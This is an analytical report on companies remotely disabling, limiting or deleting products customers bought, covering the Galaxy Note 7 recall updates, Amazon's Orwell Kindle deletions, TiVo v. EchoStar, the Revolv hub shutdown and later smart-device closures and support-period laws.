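On 17 January Verizon said "thousands" of its customers were still using the phone. They had somehow avoided the update, according to Pressman (2017), in *Thousands of Verizon Customers Won't Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones*. Verizon then decided to route all outgoing calls from these phones, except calls to 911, to its customer service line. It also said it might bill these customers for the full price of the phone, since they had already been reimbursed. The routing worked on phones without the update and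 kept emergency calls available but, like the blacklist in New Zealand, it did not stop the battery from charging.

A phone that did install the US update could no longer recharge its battery. It still ran while plugged into an external power source, according to *Verizon kills the Galaxy Note 7 with last software update* (Farooqui, 2017). The owner could look at photos or copy files off it, but could not use it unplugged once the battery was empty. Samsung made no promise about emergency calls in its US announcement like the one in Canada, and a phone that only works while plugged in is little use in an emergency away from a power source.

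Press reports disagreed about the effect of a similar Korean update in March 2017. SamMobile wrote that the phone would work if kept plugged in, while IBTimes UK wrote that even this would be "ineffective". SamMobile's account fits better with how the American phones behaved. A maker that wants people to hand in a disabled device should tell them plainly whether they can still recover their data, because people may refuse the update for fear of losing it.

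### How many phones came back, and why

The CPSC's total was 1.9 million phones, and more than 93 percent were back by 9 December, so up to an estimated 133,000 had not been returned. The table gives estimates for other dates, calculated the same way.

| Date | Share of US phones returned | Approximate number still out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2016 | Nearly 85% | 285,000 | eWeek |
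| 9 December 2016 | More than 93% | 133,000 | Samsung |
| 11 January 2017 | More than 96% | 76,000 | Engadget |
| Mid-January 2017 | 97% | 57,000 | Consumerist |

Each percentage point represents 19,000 phones, so rounding matters. The September figure of 60 percent doesn't belong in the table because the recall then covered only about 1 million US phones.

The return rates also probably count some people twice. Lee put Korean sales at about 550,000, but Zee News' *Samsung retrieves 90% Galaxy Note 7 phones in S Korea* reported that Samsung had recovered over 850,000 phones out of about 950,000. The larger total most likely includes replacements. If the US total does too, someone who swapped a phone in September and returned the new one in November counts as two returns. Double counting doesn't change the estimate of unreturned phones, but it makes owners look more cooperative than they were,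 because someone who swapped once and kept the replacement adds one returned phone and one unreturned phone to the totals.

Samsung had recovered more than 2.7 million of 3.06 million phones worldwide by December 2016, according to PhoneArena's *Galaxy Note 7 return rate hits 90%*, leaving fewer than 360,000 unreturned. Samsung's *Our safety promise* reports that more than 96 percent of 3 million phones had been returned by 23 January 2017, which left fewer than 120,000.

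The shutdown update can account for at most the rise in the return rate from 93 to 97 percent. Returns had already reached 93 percent when Samsung announced the shutdown, and T-Mobile did not begin sending the update until 27 December. PhoneArena's *Over 96% of recalled Galaxy Note 7 units have been returned* called the shutdown a successful decision and said returns had risen from about 85 percent before the update to 96 percent after it, but the 85 percent figure dates from early November.

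That rise had other possible causes. Owners could get a refund on a phone that had cost $850 to $890, plus a $25 bill credit, or a $100 credit if they exchanged it for another Samsung. The flight ban made the phone awkward to own, and Samsung had staff at the 22 largest US airports to help with returns. The company and its partners also sent 23 million text messages, about 12 for every recalled phone. Tim Baxter, president of Samsung's American business, thought the return rate was high mainly because Samsung could reach owners through the phone itself. Pamela Gilbert, a former CPSC director, said recalls had often recovered less than half of the products.

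In the five weeks before the announcement on 9 December, while US owners had the 60 percent charging cap and the pop-up reminders, the number of phones not yet returned fell by about 53 percent. In the five weeks after, it fell by about 57 percent. This comparison doesn't establish how much the shutdown contributed. It may have added very little, or it may have kept up the pace among owners who were harder to persuade, since the easy returns had already happened. The announcement could also have prompted owners to return their phones before any stopped charging.

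South Korea is a better comparison, because Samsung kept the 60 percent cap there through December. About 20 percent of Korean buyers still had their phones when PhoneArena reported the worldwide total that month. By 4 January Samsung had retrieved about 94 percent, according to The Korea Post, so the outstanding share had fallen by roughly two thirds without a shutdown. But Samsung's Korean exchange programme was due to end in December, and the deadline may have hurried people. Results in the two countries suggest that refunds, deadlines and repeated notices could bring in most of the remaining phones without a full shutdown.

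A shutdown also works on phones that nobody returns, an effect that return rates do not measure. Judging how well the update contained the hazard requires knowing how many of the last 57,000 US phones had installed it. Samsung's published return figures do not include that number, and Verizon's "thousands" covers only some of the phones still active.

### Choosing between a partial limit and a full shutdown

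Samsung used its harshest restrictions when relatively few phones remained, as the table shows.

| Market | Strongest restriction | In force from | Phones returned when Samsung or the carriers announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | No mobile service | 18 November 2016 | All but an estimated few hundred |
| Canada | Battery limit, no Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, no mobile service except 9-1-1 | 12 to 15 December 2016 | Close to 90% |
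| Europe | Charging capped at 30% | 15 December 2016 | Over 90% |
| United States | No charging, no mobile service | 27 December 2016 to 8 January 2017, depending on the carrier | Over 93% |
| South Korea | Charging capped at 15%, then no charging | 9 January 2017, then March | About 94%, then almost 97% |

TechRadar's *Samsung is restricting Galaxy Note 7 batteries to 30% in Europe* reports the European limit. ETNews (2016) predicted that Samsung would tighten the South Korean limit once returns passed 90 percent, and Samsung did. A Samsung spokeswoman told Lee that the company chose its measures country by country after talking to regulators and carriers.

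Fire risk alone would have favored disabling the phones in October, when the danger was greatest because the most phones were in use. But a shutdown then would have cut off many people before they had a refund or another phone. By December, owners had had two months to get one, and the few still using a Note 7 had ignored many messages, so disabling each phone did less harm. In the meantime, the 60 percent charging cap gave some protection. A maker with plenty of replacement phones ready could reasonably disable phones sooner.

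If the 133,000 US phones not yet returned in December had overheated at the rate reported by mid-October, one in 20,000 over about two months, Samsung could have expected about seven more cases in the next two months. This rough estimate assumes that people reported every case and that the 60 percent charging cap did nothing, and it ignores how briefly many phones had been in use. Seven small fires could justify disabling 133,000 phones because one could happen in a block of flats or on a plane, and because owners could get a full refund, so the loss to them was mostly inconvenience. The case for a shutdown would be much weaker if owners had to buy the next phone themselves.

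A partial limit can also become the permanent remedy, as it did with two of Google's Pixel phones. In January 2025 Google sent an automatic update to the Pixel 4a, a 2020 phone whose regular software support had ended in 2023, that reduced battery capacity and charging speed on some units. Google said the update was meant to improve the battery's stability, while Australia's consumer regulator published a recall notice warning of overheating and a risk of fire and burns. Developers who examined the software found that it lowered the maximum charging voltage for one supplier's batteries, and owners of affected phones reported losing about half their battery capacity. Google also removed older versions of the phone's software from its download page, which made the change harder to undo.

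Google offered affected Pixel 4a owners a free battery replacement, $50, or $100 towards a new Pixel. For a battery with a known fault, a replacement is better than anything Samsung could offer Note 7 owners, because it removes the hazard and restores the lost function. The money is a weaker remedy because an owner who takes it can keep using the old battery under the cap. Owners could also find it hard to tell from the first announcement what the company had changed and why, as happened when Apple slowed down iPhones with worn batteries.

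In July 2025, after owners reported fires, Google took a similar step with the Pixel 6a, this time saying openly that it aimed to reduce the risk of overheating. The mandatory update reduces battery capacity and charging performance after 400 charge cycles. Google offered owners a free new battery, $100, or $150 in store credit. Tying the limit to wear spares people with newer batteries, but it relies on Google being right that the danger begins at around 400 cycles. Samsung similarly relied on its belief that only the original batteries were faulty.

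Later that month an owner reported that a Pixel 6a with the update had caught fire overnight while charging. The report is unconfirmed, and one fire wouldn't show that the update failed, since the limit could still prevent most fires. A maker that chooses a partial limit should keep checking whether the limited phones catch fire. If fires continue, it needs to replace the batteries or stop the phones from charging.

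## Deleting books from Kindles after a copyright complaint

In July 2009, Amazon deleted two George Orwell novels from customers' Kindles. Unlike the Note 7 recall, the resulting lawsuit produced a written rule on when a company may delete what a customer has bought.

### How the novels disappeared

Amazon said the unauthorised editions of *1984* and *Animal Farm* had reached its Kindle store through a self-service platform for outside publishers. Italie reported that Amazon's e-mail to customers named the publisher as MobileReference, which publishes a wide range of literary titles digitally. CBC News' *Irony* (2009) reported that one buyer, Charles Slater, had paid 99 cents for *1984* the month before.

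When the rights holder complained, Amazon stopped selling the books and deleted them from customers' devices. Kindle users began reporting on 16 July that the novels had vanished, according to eWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Suit, but Will Other Issues Follow?* (2009). Amazon then e-mailed them to say it had automatically refunded the price. The e-mail did not mention piracy and implied that the publisher had chosen to withdraw the books. A spokesman, Drew Herdener, corrected this on 17 July.

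Amazon deleted the books from fewer than 2,000 Kindles, according to settlement documents cited in *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (2009). If each Kindle held one 99-cent copy, the sales in dispute came to less than $2,000. Amazon could have stopped selling the books, paid the rights holder for the copies already sold, and left those copies on customers' Kindles. CBC News reported that an authorised Kindle edition of *1984* was already on sale, but none of *Animal Farm* was, so Amazon could also have replaced the copies of *1984*.

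Amazon's refund did not make up for everything readers lost. Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old high school student in Michigan, was reading *1984* as summer homework and had made many notes. The notes survived because the Kindle stored them in a separate file, but the passages they referred to were gone. His lawyers argued in the complaint, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Highlights from the ‘1984’ lawsuit against Amazon*, that a note such as "remember this paragraph for your thesis" is useless without the paragraph.

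Antoine Bruguier, a reader in California, wrote to Amazon on 17 July asking to keep *1984*. Customer service replied that it could offer no further "insight or action".

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, apologised on the company's Kindle forum on Thursday 23 July 2009, a week after the deletions. He called Amazon's handling of the problem "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles". Technologizer's *Jeff Bezos* (2009) covered the post that afternoon, and Goel (2009), in *Amazon Chief Says Erasing Orwell Books Was ‘Stupid’*, also gave the day as Thursday. InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000* dates the apology to 23 June, but that was before the books were deleted. eWeek mentions a second, personal apology on 25 July.

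### The lawsuit and the settlement

Gawronski and Bruguier sued Amazon in Seattle on 30 July, hoping to represent all affected customers. They accused it of breaking its contract and of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, by accessing their Kindles without authorisation. They also made two older kinds of claim, trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's movable property) and conversion (treating someone else's property as one's own). They said Amazon had never disclosed that it could delete purchased books remotely.

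InformationWeek reported that Amazon's contract described Kindle books as licensed, not sold, but that lawyers argued it did not clearly permit deletion. *Remote Deletion and Copyright* (2011), a note in the *Virginia Law Review*, argued that even a clearly worded deletion term would have been of questionable validity. The settlement left the point undecided.

In early September, while the suit was pending, Amazon offered all affected customers either the books back free, with their notes restored, or $30 as a gift certificate or cheque. International Business Times' *Amazon settles Kindle lawsuit over 1984 copy* reported that customers got both the book and the money, but Helft (2009), in *Amazon.com Offers to Replace Copies of Orwell Book*, and eWeek describe a choice. The offer showed that Amazon could supply lawful copies by September at the latest. The plaintiffs acknowledged in the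 settlement that it also made a judge unlikely to let the case proceed as a class action.

The two sides filed the settlement on 25 September. Amazon agreed to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers $150,000, and the lead law firm, KamberEdelson, promised to give its share to charity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to pay $150,000 over Kindle eating Orwell* (2009), Gawronski's compensation was a $30 gift certificate.

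Amazon also promised that it would "not remotely delete or modify" works on devices bought and used in the United States, with four exceptions. TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* reproduced the wording. Amazon may delete or modify a work if:

- the user consents;
- the user asks for a refund or fails to pay, for example because a bank declines the card payment;
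- "a judicial or regulatory order requires such deletion or modification"; or
- the step is "reasonably necessary to protect the consumer or the operation of a Device or network", for example to remove harmful code hidden in a book.

The promise does not apply to apps, software or other code, to blogs and similar short-lived content, or to content that a publisher intends to replace with newer versions.

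It is also unclear who could enforce the agreement. The plaintiffs never asked the court to certify a class, meaning a group of customers they could represent, according to the order dismissing *Gawronski et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. Another Kindle owner whose book disappeared might have to show a right to rely on an agreement between Amazon and two other people.

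### Would the rule have prevented the original deletion?

The rule would have forbidden what Amazon did in July 2009. Amazon had not asked for consent, and Bruguier had expressly asked to keep the book. Customers had paid, and none had requested the refunds Amazon gave them. The rights holder had complained, but no court or regulator had ordered a deletion. The last exception is the loosest, since harmful code is only one example of what it covers, and Amazon might have argued that deletion protected customers from owning pirated books. This argument would have been weak, because an unauthorised copy of *1984* does not damage a Kindle, and a rights holder would be unlikely to pursue people who had bought it in good faith.

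Engadget answered in *Amazon clarifies Kindle book-deletion policy, can still delete books* that Amazon could still delete customers' books if a rights holder persuaded a sympathetic judge, and that Amazon would then take less of the blame. It added that no judge can order a bookseller to enter a customer's house and take back a printed book.

Requiring a court order still matters. A rights holder who only has to send a complaint can get a book deleted within days, without anyone outside Amazon checking the claim. To get an order, the rights holder has to present evidence, and the judge can ask whether payment would be enough. For fewer than 2,000 cheap copies, it probably would be. Few rights holders would sue, because a lawsuit would cost far more than those copies earned.

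This protection is weaker if nobody in court argues for the readers, who would probably not be parties to the case. The unauthorised seller might not appear, and Amazon would have little reason to spend money defending 99-cent books. The exception also allows deletion on a regulator's order, which may not require a court hearing. A stronger rule would require Amazon to notify affected customers before a hearing and to ask the judge to consider payment or a replacement copy before deletion.

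The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, argued that any settlement should require Amazon to disable "permanently and irrevocably" its ability to delete customers' books. A promise not to delete books would not stop an intruder who gained control of the deletion command, and a court could not order Amazon to use a command that no longer existed. But Amazon would then be unable to remove a malicious file from Kindles whose owners ignored a warning. That loss seems small for ordinary books. Amazon could keep a tool that disables harmful code and give up the one that deletes books, although a court might then order it to rebuild the deletion tool.

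### What Amazon has limited since 2009

Amazon can limit purchased books without deleting them, and its 2009 promise covers little of this. In early 2023, British readers found that the text of Roald Dahl children's e-books they had already bought had been replaced with a new version. Dahl's publisher, Puffin, had revised the books to remove language it thought might offend. Amazon promised not to modify or delete books, but only on devices bought and used in the United States.

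An American reader in the same position might not have done better. The exclusion for content that "the publisher intends to be updated and replaced" makes sense for newspapers and textbooks, which Amazon was then adding to the Kindle, but a publisher could try to apply it to a revised novel. Amazon could also argue that anyone who leaves automatic book updates on has consented. Outdated textbooks and first editions of novels should be treated differently, and a clearer rule would let readers keep the version they bought.

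On 26 February 2025, Amazon removed the option to download purchased Kindle books from its website to a computer, from which customers could copy them to a Kindle by cable. Books already on people's devices stayed there, so the change did not break the promise. But customers lost a simple way to keep a copy that Amazon could not delete remotely. EFF had argued in 2009 that Gawronski could have protected the book and notes with a backup if Amazon had sold books without copy protection.

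On 20 May 2026, Amazon closed its store to Kindles released in 2012 or earlier. Owners can still read the books already on those devices but cannot buy, borrow or download more on them. An owner who resets such a Kindle to factory settings cannot register it again, and so cannot get the books back on it. The promise does not cover this either, because Amazon deletes nothing, and the purchased books remain available on newer devices and in the Kindle app. For someone who owns only the old Kindle, though, a reset has much the same effect as a deletion. Amazon should at least make sure owners know this before they try a reset to fix a minor fault.

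*Kindle Store Terms of Use*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, describes access to purchased content as revocable and dependent on the customer following the agreement and Amazon continuing to run the service. Amazon can rewrite these terms by publishing a new version, but it cannot change the settlement that way. In July 2026 it removed the terms' section on Kindle Vella, a serial-fiction service, including a guarantee that the tokens customers bought to unlock episodes would not expire.

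### A court order to disable recorders in customers' homes

Critics of the settlement worried about what a judge might order. A US patent case from the same years, *TiVo v. EchoStar*, involved an order to disable equipment in millions of homes. TiVo made digital video recorders (DVRs), which save television programmes on a hard disk so that viewers can pause or rewind live broadcasts. It held a patent on recording and playing back at the same time. EchoStar, whose Dish Network sold satellite television, supplied subscribers with receivers that did this too. TiVo sued in 2004, and in 2006 a jury found that eight EchoStar models infringed the patent and awarded TiVo about $74 million.

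Judge David Folsom then ordered EchoStar to stop selling those models. He also gave the company 30 days to disable recording and playback in all but 192,708 of the units subscribers already had, according to the order quoted in *TiVo Inc. v. EchoStar Corporation* (Lourie, 2010). This was forced degradation, because the boxes would still have received satellite television, and function withdrawal, because the recorders endangered nobody.

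Truth on the Market's *TiVo v. EchoStar* (2010) explained that the exempt boxes were ones for which the jury had already made EchoStar pay. TiVo's lawyers had said they would not seek to disable units for which TiVo received lost profits, the money it would have made by selling the recorders itself. That payment in effect compensated TiVo as if those customers were its own.

EchoStar argued that an order covering existing boxes would take recorders away from "three million families who are innocent of any wrongdoing". The judge rejected this argument in *TiVo Inc. v. Echostar Communications Corp* (Folsom, 2006), reasoning that the customers' hardship was a consequence of EchoStar's infringement and so did not count against the order. He also noted that people used the boxes for entertainment, not public health, and that TiVo, a small company with one main product, was losing customers in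 a young market where people tended to stay with their first supplier.

This reasoning is sound if we consider only the two companies, because otherwise an infringer could protect itself by signing up as many customers as possible before the trial. It is much harder to defend from the side of the customers, who had bought a service in good faith and had no part in the lawsuit. The judge's reasons did not mention refunds or replacements for them. A court could stop the infringer from profiting and still weigh the customers' loss, for example by giving the company time to replace the boxes first.

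EchoStar's ability to disable recording remotely also helped TiVo get the order. EchoStar did not dispute that it could do this with software sent straight to the boxes, and Folsom concluded that doing so, "though cumbersome", would not be a weighty hardship. Without an update channel, EchoStar would have had to visit or write to millions of homes, and the judge might have weighed the hardships differently. This supports EFF's view that a court is more likely to order a company to alter its customers' devices if the company can do so remotely.

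EchoStar did not disable the recorders. An appeals court put the order on hold until 2008, when it upheld the part of the verdict concerning software. Meanwhile, EchoStar had 15 engineers work for about a year on software meant to avoid the patent, and sent it to the existing boxes. In 2009 Judge Folsom held the company in contempt, finding that the new software still infringed. The judge said EchoStar would have been in contempt even if the software had not infringed, because the order was to disable recording altogether. In September 2009 the judge awarded TiVo about $110 million in further damages and $90 million in sanctions, according to Docket Report (2009).

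EchoStar argued that the order covered only the infringing recorder software, so replacing that software was enough. In April 2011 the full appeals court rejected this argument by seven votes to five. It held that the order covered all recording on the named models and that EchoStar should have challenged the order's breadth in its first appeal. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2011), the court upheld the $90 million sanction but sent the question of whether the new software infringed back to Judge Folsom. The five dissenting judges thought EchoStar's reading was reasonable. A company that receives an order like this should immediately ask the court whether it must remove a function or only one way of providing it.

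The International Intellectual Property Institute (2011), which had supported TiVo in the case, quoted the court as saying that EchoStar had not disabled recording "in even a single" infringing receiver. The company had good financial reasons to hold out, since Sanford Bernstein analyst Craig Moffett estimated that disabling and replacing the boxes could cost up to $3 billion, according to the Benton Institute's *Appeals Court Affirms That Dish Must Disable DVRs In TiVo Case*. The delay also gave customers time to move to newer boxes. *Dish in contempt of court in TiVo patent fight* (Tessler, 2011) reported that Dish said it had upgraded most subscribers to boxes that did not use the disputed technology and would quickly upgrade the rest if it had to.

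On 2 May 2011, less than two weeks after the ruling, Dish and EchoStar settled with TiVo. They agreed to pay $500 million, including $300 million up front, and TiVo licensed the patent to them until it expired. The companies also agreed to end every injunction in the case (EchoStar, 2011). Moffett had predicted that the threat of an imminent shutdown would force Dish to settle. Subscribers who still had the older boxes could keep recording, and TiVo was paid for the use of its patent. TiVo could have been paid without an order against subscribers' recorders, though perhaps not as much.

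## Closing the service a product needs, as with the Revolv hub

Nest disabled the Revolv hub by shutting down a server that Nest ran and the hub relied on. It didn't have to alter the hubs themselves, whereas Amazon had to access customers' Kindles to delete the Orwell novels.

Revolv, a start-up, began selling the hub around September 2013. Smart bulbs, locks and thermostats use incompatible radio systems, such as Z-Wave, ZigBee and Insteon, which phones generally can't use. The hub passed commands between these devices and the owner's phone. Sound & Vision's *Revolv Hub Home Automation Controller* reports that the hub contained seven radios, but only three worked at the time, and Revolv planned to activate the others later. The price included future updates and a "lifetime subscription" to Revolv's online service.

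### Why the hub stopped when the server closed

The app reached the hub partly over the home's Wi-Fi and partly through Revolv's servers. Owners could switch devices by hand or set triggers, such as a time of day, the phone's location or the opening of a door. The trade magazine CE Pro, in *The Lessons and Over-Dramatization of the Google Nest Revolv IoT Thing*, advised readers to choose products with enough "local intelligence" to keep some central control after the online service closes, and wrote that Revolv was not one of them. Like a lease that fails closed, the hub stopped working when the service was no longer available.

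The Revolv hub did not have to depend on an internet service. Corbet (2016) argued in *The Internet of bricks* that it "should be able to carry out its basic functions" without one, since otherwise it would fail whenever the home's connection did. Corbet thought only control from outside the home would be difficult. Checking the functions one by one leads to much the same conclusion.

| Function | What it needs | Could it have stayed local? |
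|---|---|---|
| Switch a lamp from a phone at home | Phone, Wi-Fi, the hub's radio | Yes |
| Turn lights on at a set time | A clock and a stored schedule | Yes |
| Turn on a light when a door opens | The hub's radio and a stored rule | Yes |
| Turn off the heating from the office | A route into the home network | Only if the owner set up a route or ran a server |
| React when the owner leaves home | The phone's location, or a sign that it has left | Partly, since the hub could notice the phone leaving the Wi-Fi |
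| Add new devices and fix security holes | Somebody to write the software | No |

Sound & Vision described the lifetime subscription as covering remote access and the location feature, the two functions that most clearly need a server. A buyer who read that had good reason to assume the lamp and the schedule depended only on the hub.

The hub's hardware was probably powerful enough to do the server's work. A reader commenting under Hackaday's *Alphabet To Turn Off Revolv's Lights* (2016) identified the processor as the kind used in the BeagleBone, a small computer for hobbyists. Another, who had looked through the hub's software, reported that it already made three of the radios reachable over a network. These comments are unverified, but they fit Corbet's description of a locked-down box running Linux. A young company still has reasons to put the work on a server, since it can fix a fault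 once for everybody and the app behaves the same at home and away.

Accounts differ on how Nest would disable the hubs. Home Assistant, a project that makes free home-automation software, said in *Your hub should be local and open* (2016) that Google was sending each hub an update that would make it useless. FTC staff, who had confidential information from Nest, described a decision to shut down the services the hub needed. Their account is more reliable. The difference matters to anyone hoping to revive a hub, because closing a server leaves the hub's own software intact.

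MoneySense's *Who really owns your connected device?* says it is hard to imagine Nest doing the same to a thermostat. In October 2025 Google, which by then ran Nest, ended the online service for its oldest Nest thermostats. Owners could no longer control them by phone, but the closure left nobody without heating because the dial and the heating schedules worked without the service.

### From case-by-case compensation to full refunds

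Nest bought Revolv in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub, but kept the service running. In late February 2016 it announced through the app and Revolv's website that the hub and app would stop working on 15 May. In the message, reproduced by The Next Web, the team explained that it was putting all its energy into Works with Nest, a programme for linking other companies' devices to Nest's. It added in a note underneath that the one-year warranty had expired on every hub.

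The announcement attracted little attention until 4 April, when Arlo Gilbert, who ran a company making medical apps, attacked it in a post on Medium. Gilbert used the hub for indoor and outdoor lights, a music system and a homemade burglar deterrent. Two days later Nest replied that owners had been given 75 days' notice and that it would work with them "on a case-by-case basis", including on compensation, according to *Nest's Meager Response To Revolv Users Falls Short* (Pressman, 2016). A correction to that article said Nest had been contacting customers and paying some compensation since February.

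Within a couple of weeks Nest offered everyone a full refund. Perzanowski, writing on perzanow.ski, guessed that the FTC's investigation had a lot to do with this, and recalled that the agency's lawyers already knew about Revolv on the morning the story broke. Bad publicity would also explain the change, and refunding a small number of hubs cost Alphabet, the parent company of Nest and Google, very little. Nest also began e-mailing buyers, which reached people the app could not, such as someone who had put the hub in a cupboard a year earlier. The service closed on 19 June, five weeks after the announced date.

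### The FTC's unfairness test

On 7 July 2016 Mary Engle, who was in charge of advertising practices at the FTC, wrote to Nest to close her staff's investigation into whether the shutdown broke Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

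Engle wrote that the staff had been concerned about an "unjustified, substantial consumer injury". Each owner stood to lose a $299 device and the hours spent setting it up. The locks and bulbs were mostly still usable with another hub that had the right radios. A loss of this size can count as substantial if enough people suffer it, and Engle cited a case in which each person lost less. Orkin, a pest-control company, had promised customers "lifetime" protection for a fixed annual renewal fee and then raised the fee. More than 200,000 customers paid over $7 million extra, or about $35 each. The Commission held in 1986 that this was unfair, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision two years later.

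The Commission did not have to show that Orkin meant to cheat anyone when it sold the contracts. By the same reasoning, a maker that sincerely promises lifetime service can act unfairly by ending it. But Orkin had broken written contracts that stated a price, while Revolv's "lifetime" could have meant the life of the owner, the hub or the company. Engle cited the Orkin case with "cf.", which lawyers use for support by analogy. James Grimmelmann, a law professor quoted in Business Insider's *The smart-home device that Google is deliberately disabling*, thought the promise made the shutdown deceptive as well as unfair.

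It is less clear whether owners could have avoided the loss. CE Pro's writer thought they could, because anyone who knew enough to buy a $300 smart-home hub from a start-up knew that start-ups usually fail, and no start-up can predict how long it will last. That is a fair warning to buyers, but it fits this case poorly because Revolv had advertised a lifetime subscription, and the company that closed the service belonged to one of the richest groups in the world. Once Nest gave notice, an ordinary owner could do nothing to keep the hub running.

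Closing the service saved money and freed engineers to work on products that more people used. Nest could have kept nearly all of those benefits and still refunded every buyer, as it later did, so the savings don't justify leaving owners with the loss. Engle's letter did not discuss the savings.

She closed the file because only a limited number of hubs had been sold, and Nest had given full refunds and announced the shutdown on its website, in the app and by e-mail. She added that the decision "should not be construed as a determination that a violation did not occur", and that the Commission could still act. The letter came from staff, not from the commissioners who decide cases. A maker that stranded 100,000 customers without refunds could not rely on the letter, because two of the reasons for closing the Nest file would not apply. Perzanowski was left asking which injuries, short of making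 a device inoperable, the FTC would take seriously.

### How later closures ended

Customers of Futurehome, a Norwegian company, were harmed in this way in 2025. It had sold a hub for a one-time fee to 38,000 households, which used it to dim lights, lower the heating at night and charge cars on cheap overnight power. After a bankruptcy, owners had to pay $117 a year for features that had been free, according to Rojas (2026), in *A smart home hub sold once for a flat fee*. Only the service had changed, not the hub itself. This is forced degradation that owners can pay to undo. Some may prefer that to a hub that no longer works, and a business that has just failed may have no other way to pay for its servers. But the owners had already paid once, and nothing in the arrangement stops the fee from rising.

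Belkin closed the online service for most of its Wemo smart plugs and switches on 31 January 2026, after about six months' notice. *5 Dead Smart Home Gadgets That We Still Miss* (Luis, 2026) includes the plugs. Belkin offered partial refunds, but only on products still under warranty, so most long-time owners got nothing. Plugs that owners had already connected to Apple's HomeKit kept working there, because HomeKit can control devices over the home network.

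The Humane AI Pin was a $699 device that people clipped to their clothes and talked to. It needed a $24 monthly subscription and answered questions by sending them to AI models on remote servers. On 18 February 2025, Humane announced that HP was buying much of the company for $116 million and that the pins would stop working ten days later. Only buyers still within the 90-day return period could get a refund. Humane said the pins would still be able to show their battery level.

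The Revolv hub could have switched a lamp by itself, but Humane's pin depended on hosted models far too large to run on a device worn on a jacket. Humane could have refunded more people or given them longer to save their photos, but it couldn't have made the pin do its main job without a server.

Embodied, which sold an $800 talking robot for children called Moxie, partly avoided this problem. After announcing in December 2024 that it was closing, it helped release software that lets owners run a replacement server on a home computer. The robot can keep talking if its owner also has an account with a company that hosts a language model. The robot then depends on a larger company instead of a failing start-up, which is an improvement, but the software doesn't help parents who can't set up a server.

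Bose's customers lost less. In October 2025 Bose said it would close the online service for its SoundTouch speakers in February 2026. After complaints, it postponed the closure to May, promised an updated app that would keep the local functions working, and published documentation of the commands the speakers accept so that other developers could write apps for them. Bose did not release the speakers' own software, and didn't need to, because the speakers already accepted commands over the home network.

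### Letting owners take over

Home Assistant's founders wanted Google to open up the Revolv hub's software, as the makers of another hub, the Ninja Sphere, had done, so that owners could decide what happened to their hubs. Owners would have needed to know what messages the hub exchanged with its server, and the hub would have had to accept a different server or different software. If a hub runs only software signed with the maker's private key, it will reject anything an owner writes, however good the documentation. The maker of such a hub therefore has to send out a last update that removes the check, while it still has the key and engineers who understand the product.

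Removing the check also helps intruders, who could install their own software on a hub that controls door locks. A sensible compromise is to let the owner remove the check only by pressing a button on the device, so that nobody can do it over the internet.

Owners who try to keep a device working without the maker's help may run into copyright law. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids breaking a digital lock that protects software. EFF explained in 2016 that video game companies had argued this ban covered players who altered a game to keep it running after the company stopped supporting it. EFF won an exemption for local play, but nobody had asked for one for home hubs, which left Revolv's owners in a legal grey area. Regulators have since allowed people to break such locks to repair home systems and other consumer devices. The exemption doesn't extend to distributing tools for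 breaking the locks, and few owners can write their own. Perzanowski thought full refunds were the best outcome for most Revolv owners, short of making Nest keep the service going, but noted that some would have preferred to adapt the code.

### Laws on telling buyers how long support will last

For a 2024 survey of 184 products, FTC staff checked product pages and searched Google for up to three minutes per product, and found no support period for 124 of them. Two makers promised "lifetime" support on the product page, but elsewhere on their sites one gave an end date of 2028 and the other said it had stopped security updates in 2021. The staff suggested that not stating a support period could break the federal law on written warranties, which covers products costing more than $15, and could be deceptive if the maker had implied that the product would last.

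The United Kingdom already requires makers to publish the minimum period for which a product will get security updates. In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act will generally require at least five years of security fixes, with most duties applying from December 2027. Both laws deal with security, so a maker could comply and still close the server that makes the product useful.

American consumer groups have proposed going further. Consumer Reports' model law, the *Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Act* (2025), counts the app and the necessary online service as part of the product and requires at least a year between the last sale and the end of support. In a Consumer Reports survey, 72 percent of Americans who own smart devices wanted makers to be required to disclose how long they will support the software. A New York bill published by the New York State Senate would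 stop makers from shortening a support period they had disclosed and require them to list the features buyers will lose.

California came close to passing a law of this kind. Its Senate voted 30 to 8 for SB 898, which set a five-year minimum for support and required notice six months before support ended and again on the day. Business groups objected that one rule could not suit such different products, and that a supplier might stop making a part years after a product went on sale. In response, according to the analysis in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 898* (2026), the bill's author agreed to replace the five-year minimum with whatever a consumer could reasonably expect, judged by things like price and advertising. The author also agreed to let makers cut a promised period short in circumstances beyond their control, including bankruptcy. An Assembly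 committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 898* (2026).

The objection about parts is reasonable against a fixed minimum but weak against a duty to disclose, since a maker that is unsure can promise less. The bankruptcy exception is harder to avoid, because a company with no money can't run a server whatever the law requires. But the exception removes the promise when customers most need it, as in Futurehome's case. Makers also can't e-mail a notice to people who buy their devices secondhand. *A Giga-Sunset For Gigaset IoT Devices* (Voronova, 2024) shows eBay listings for smart-home devices that no longer did anything after the German company Gigaset closed its servers in 2024.

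### What to decide before the first sale

After closing its Revolv investigation, the FTC published questions for makers of connected products. It asked whether they are selling a device, a service or both, and whether the customer is renting it for a fixed term or buying something to rely on for the life of the device. It also asked whether a reasonable buyer would expect the product to have an "expiration date". A maker that can't answer these questions is likely to give its customers the wrong impression, and promising "lifetime" service is a bad idea unless the maker has worked out the cost.

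Suppose a maker earns $40 on each hub it sells, and the servers and staff cost $400,000 a year however many hubs are in use. With 100,000 hubs, the service costs $4 per hub each year, so the profit pays for ten years. With 10,000 hubs, it costs $40 per hub and the profit lasts one year. A one-time price works only if the product sells well, and the maker doesn't know whether it will when it prints "lifetime" on the box. It could charge a subscription from the start, which is honest but puts some buyers off, or promise service until a date it can afford and extend it if sales are good.

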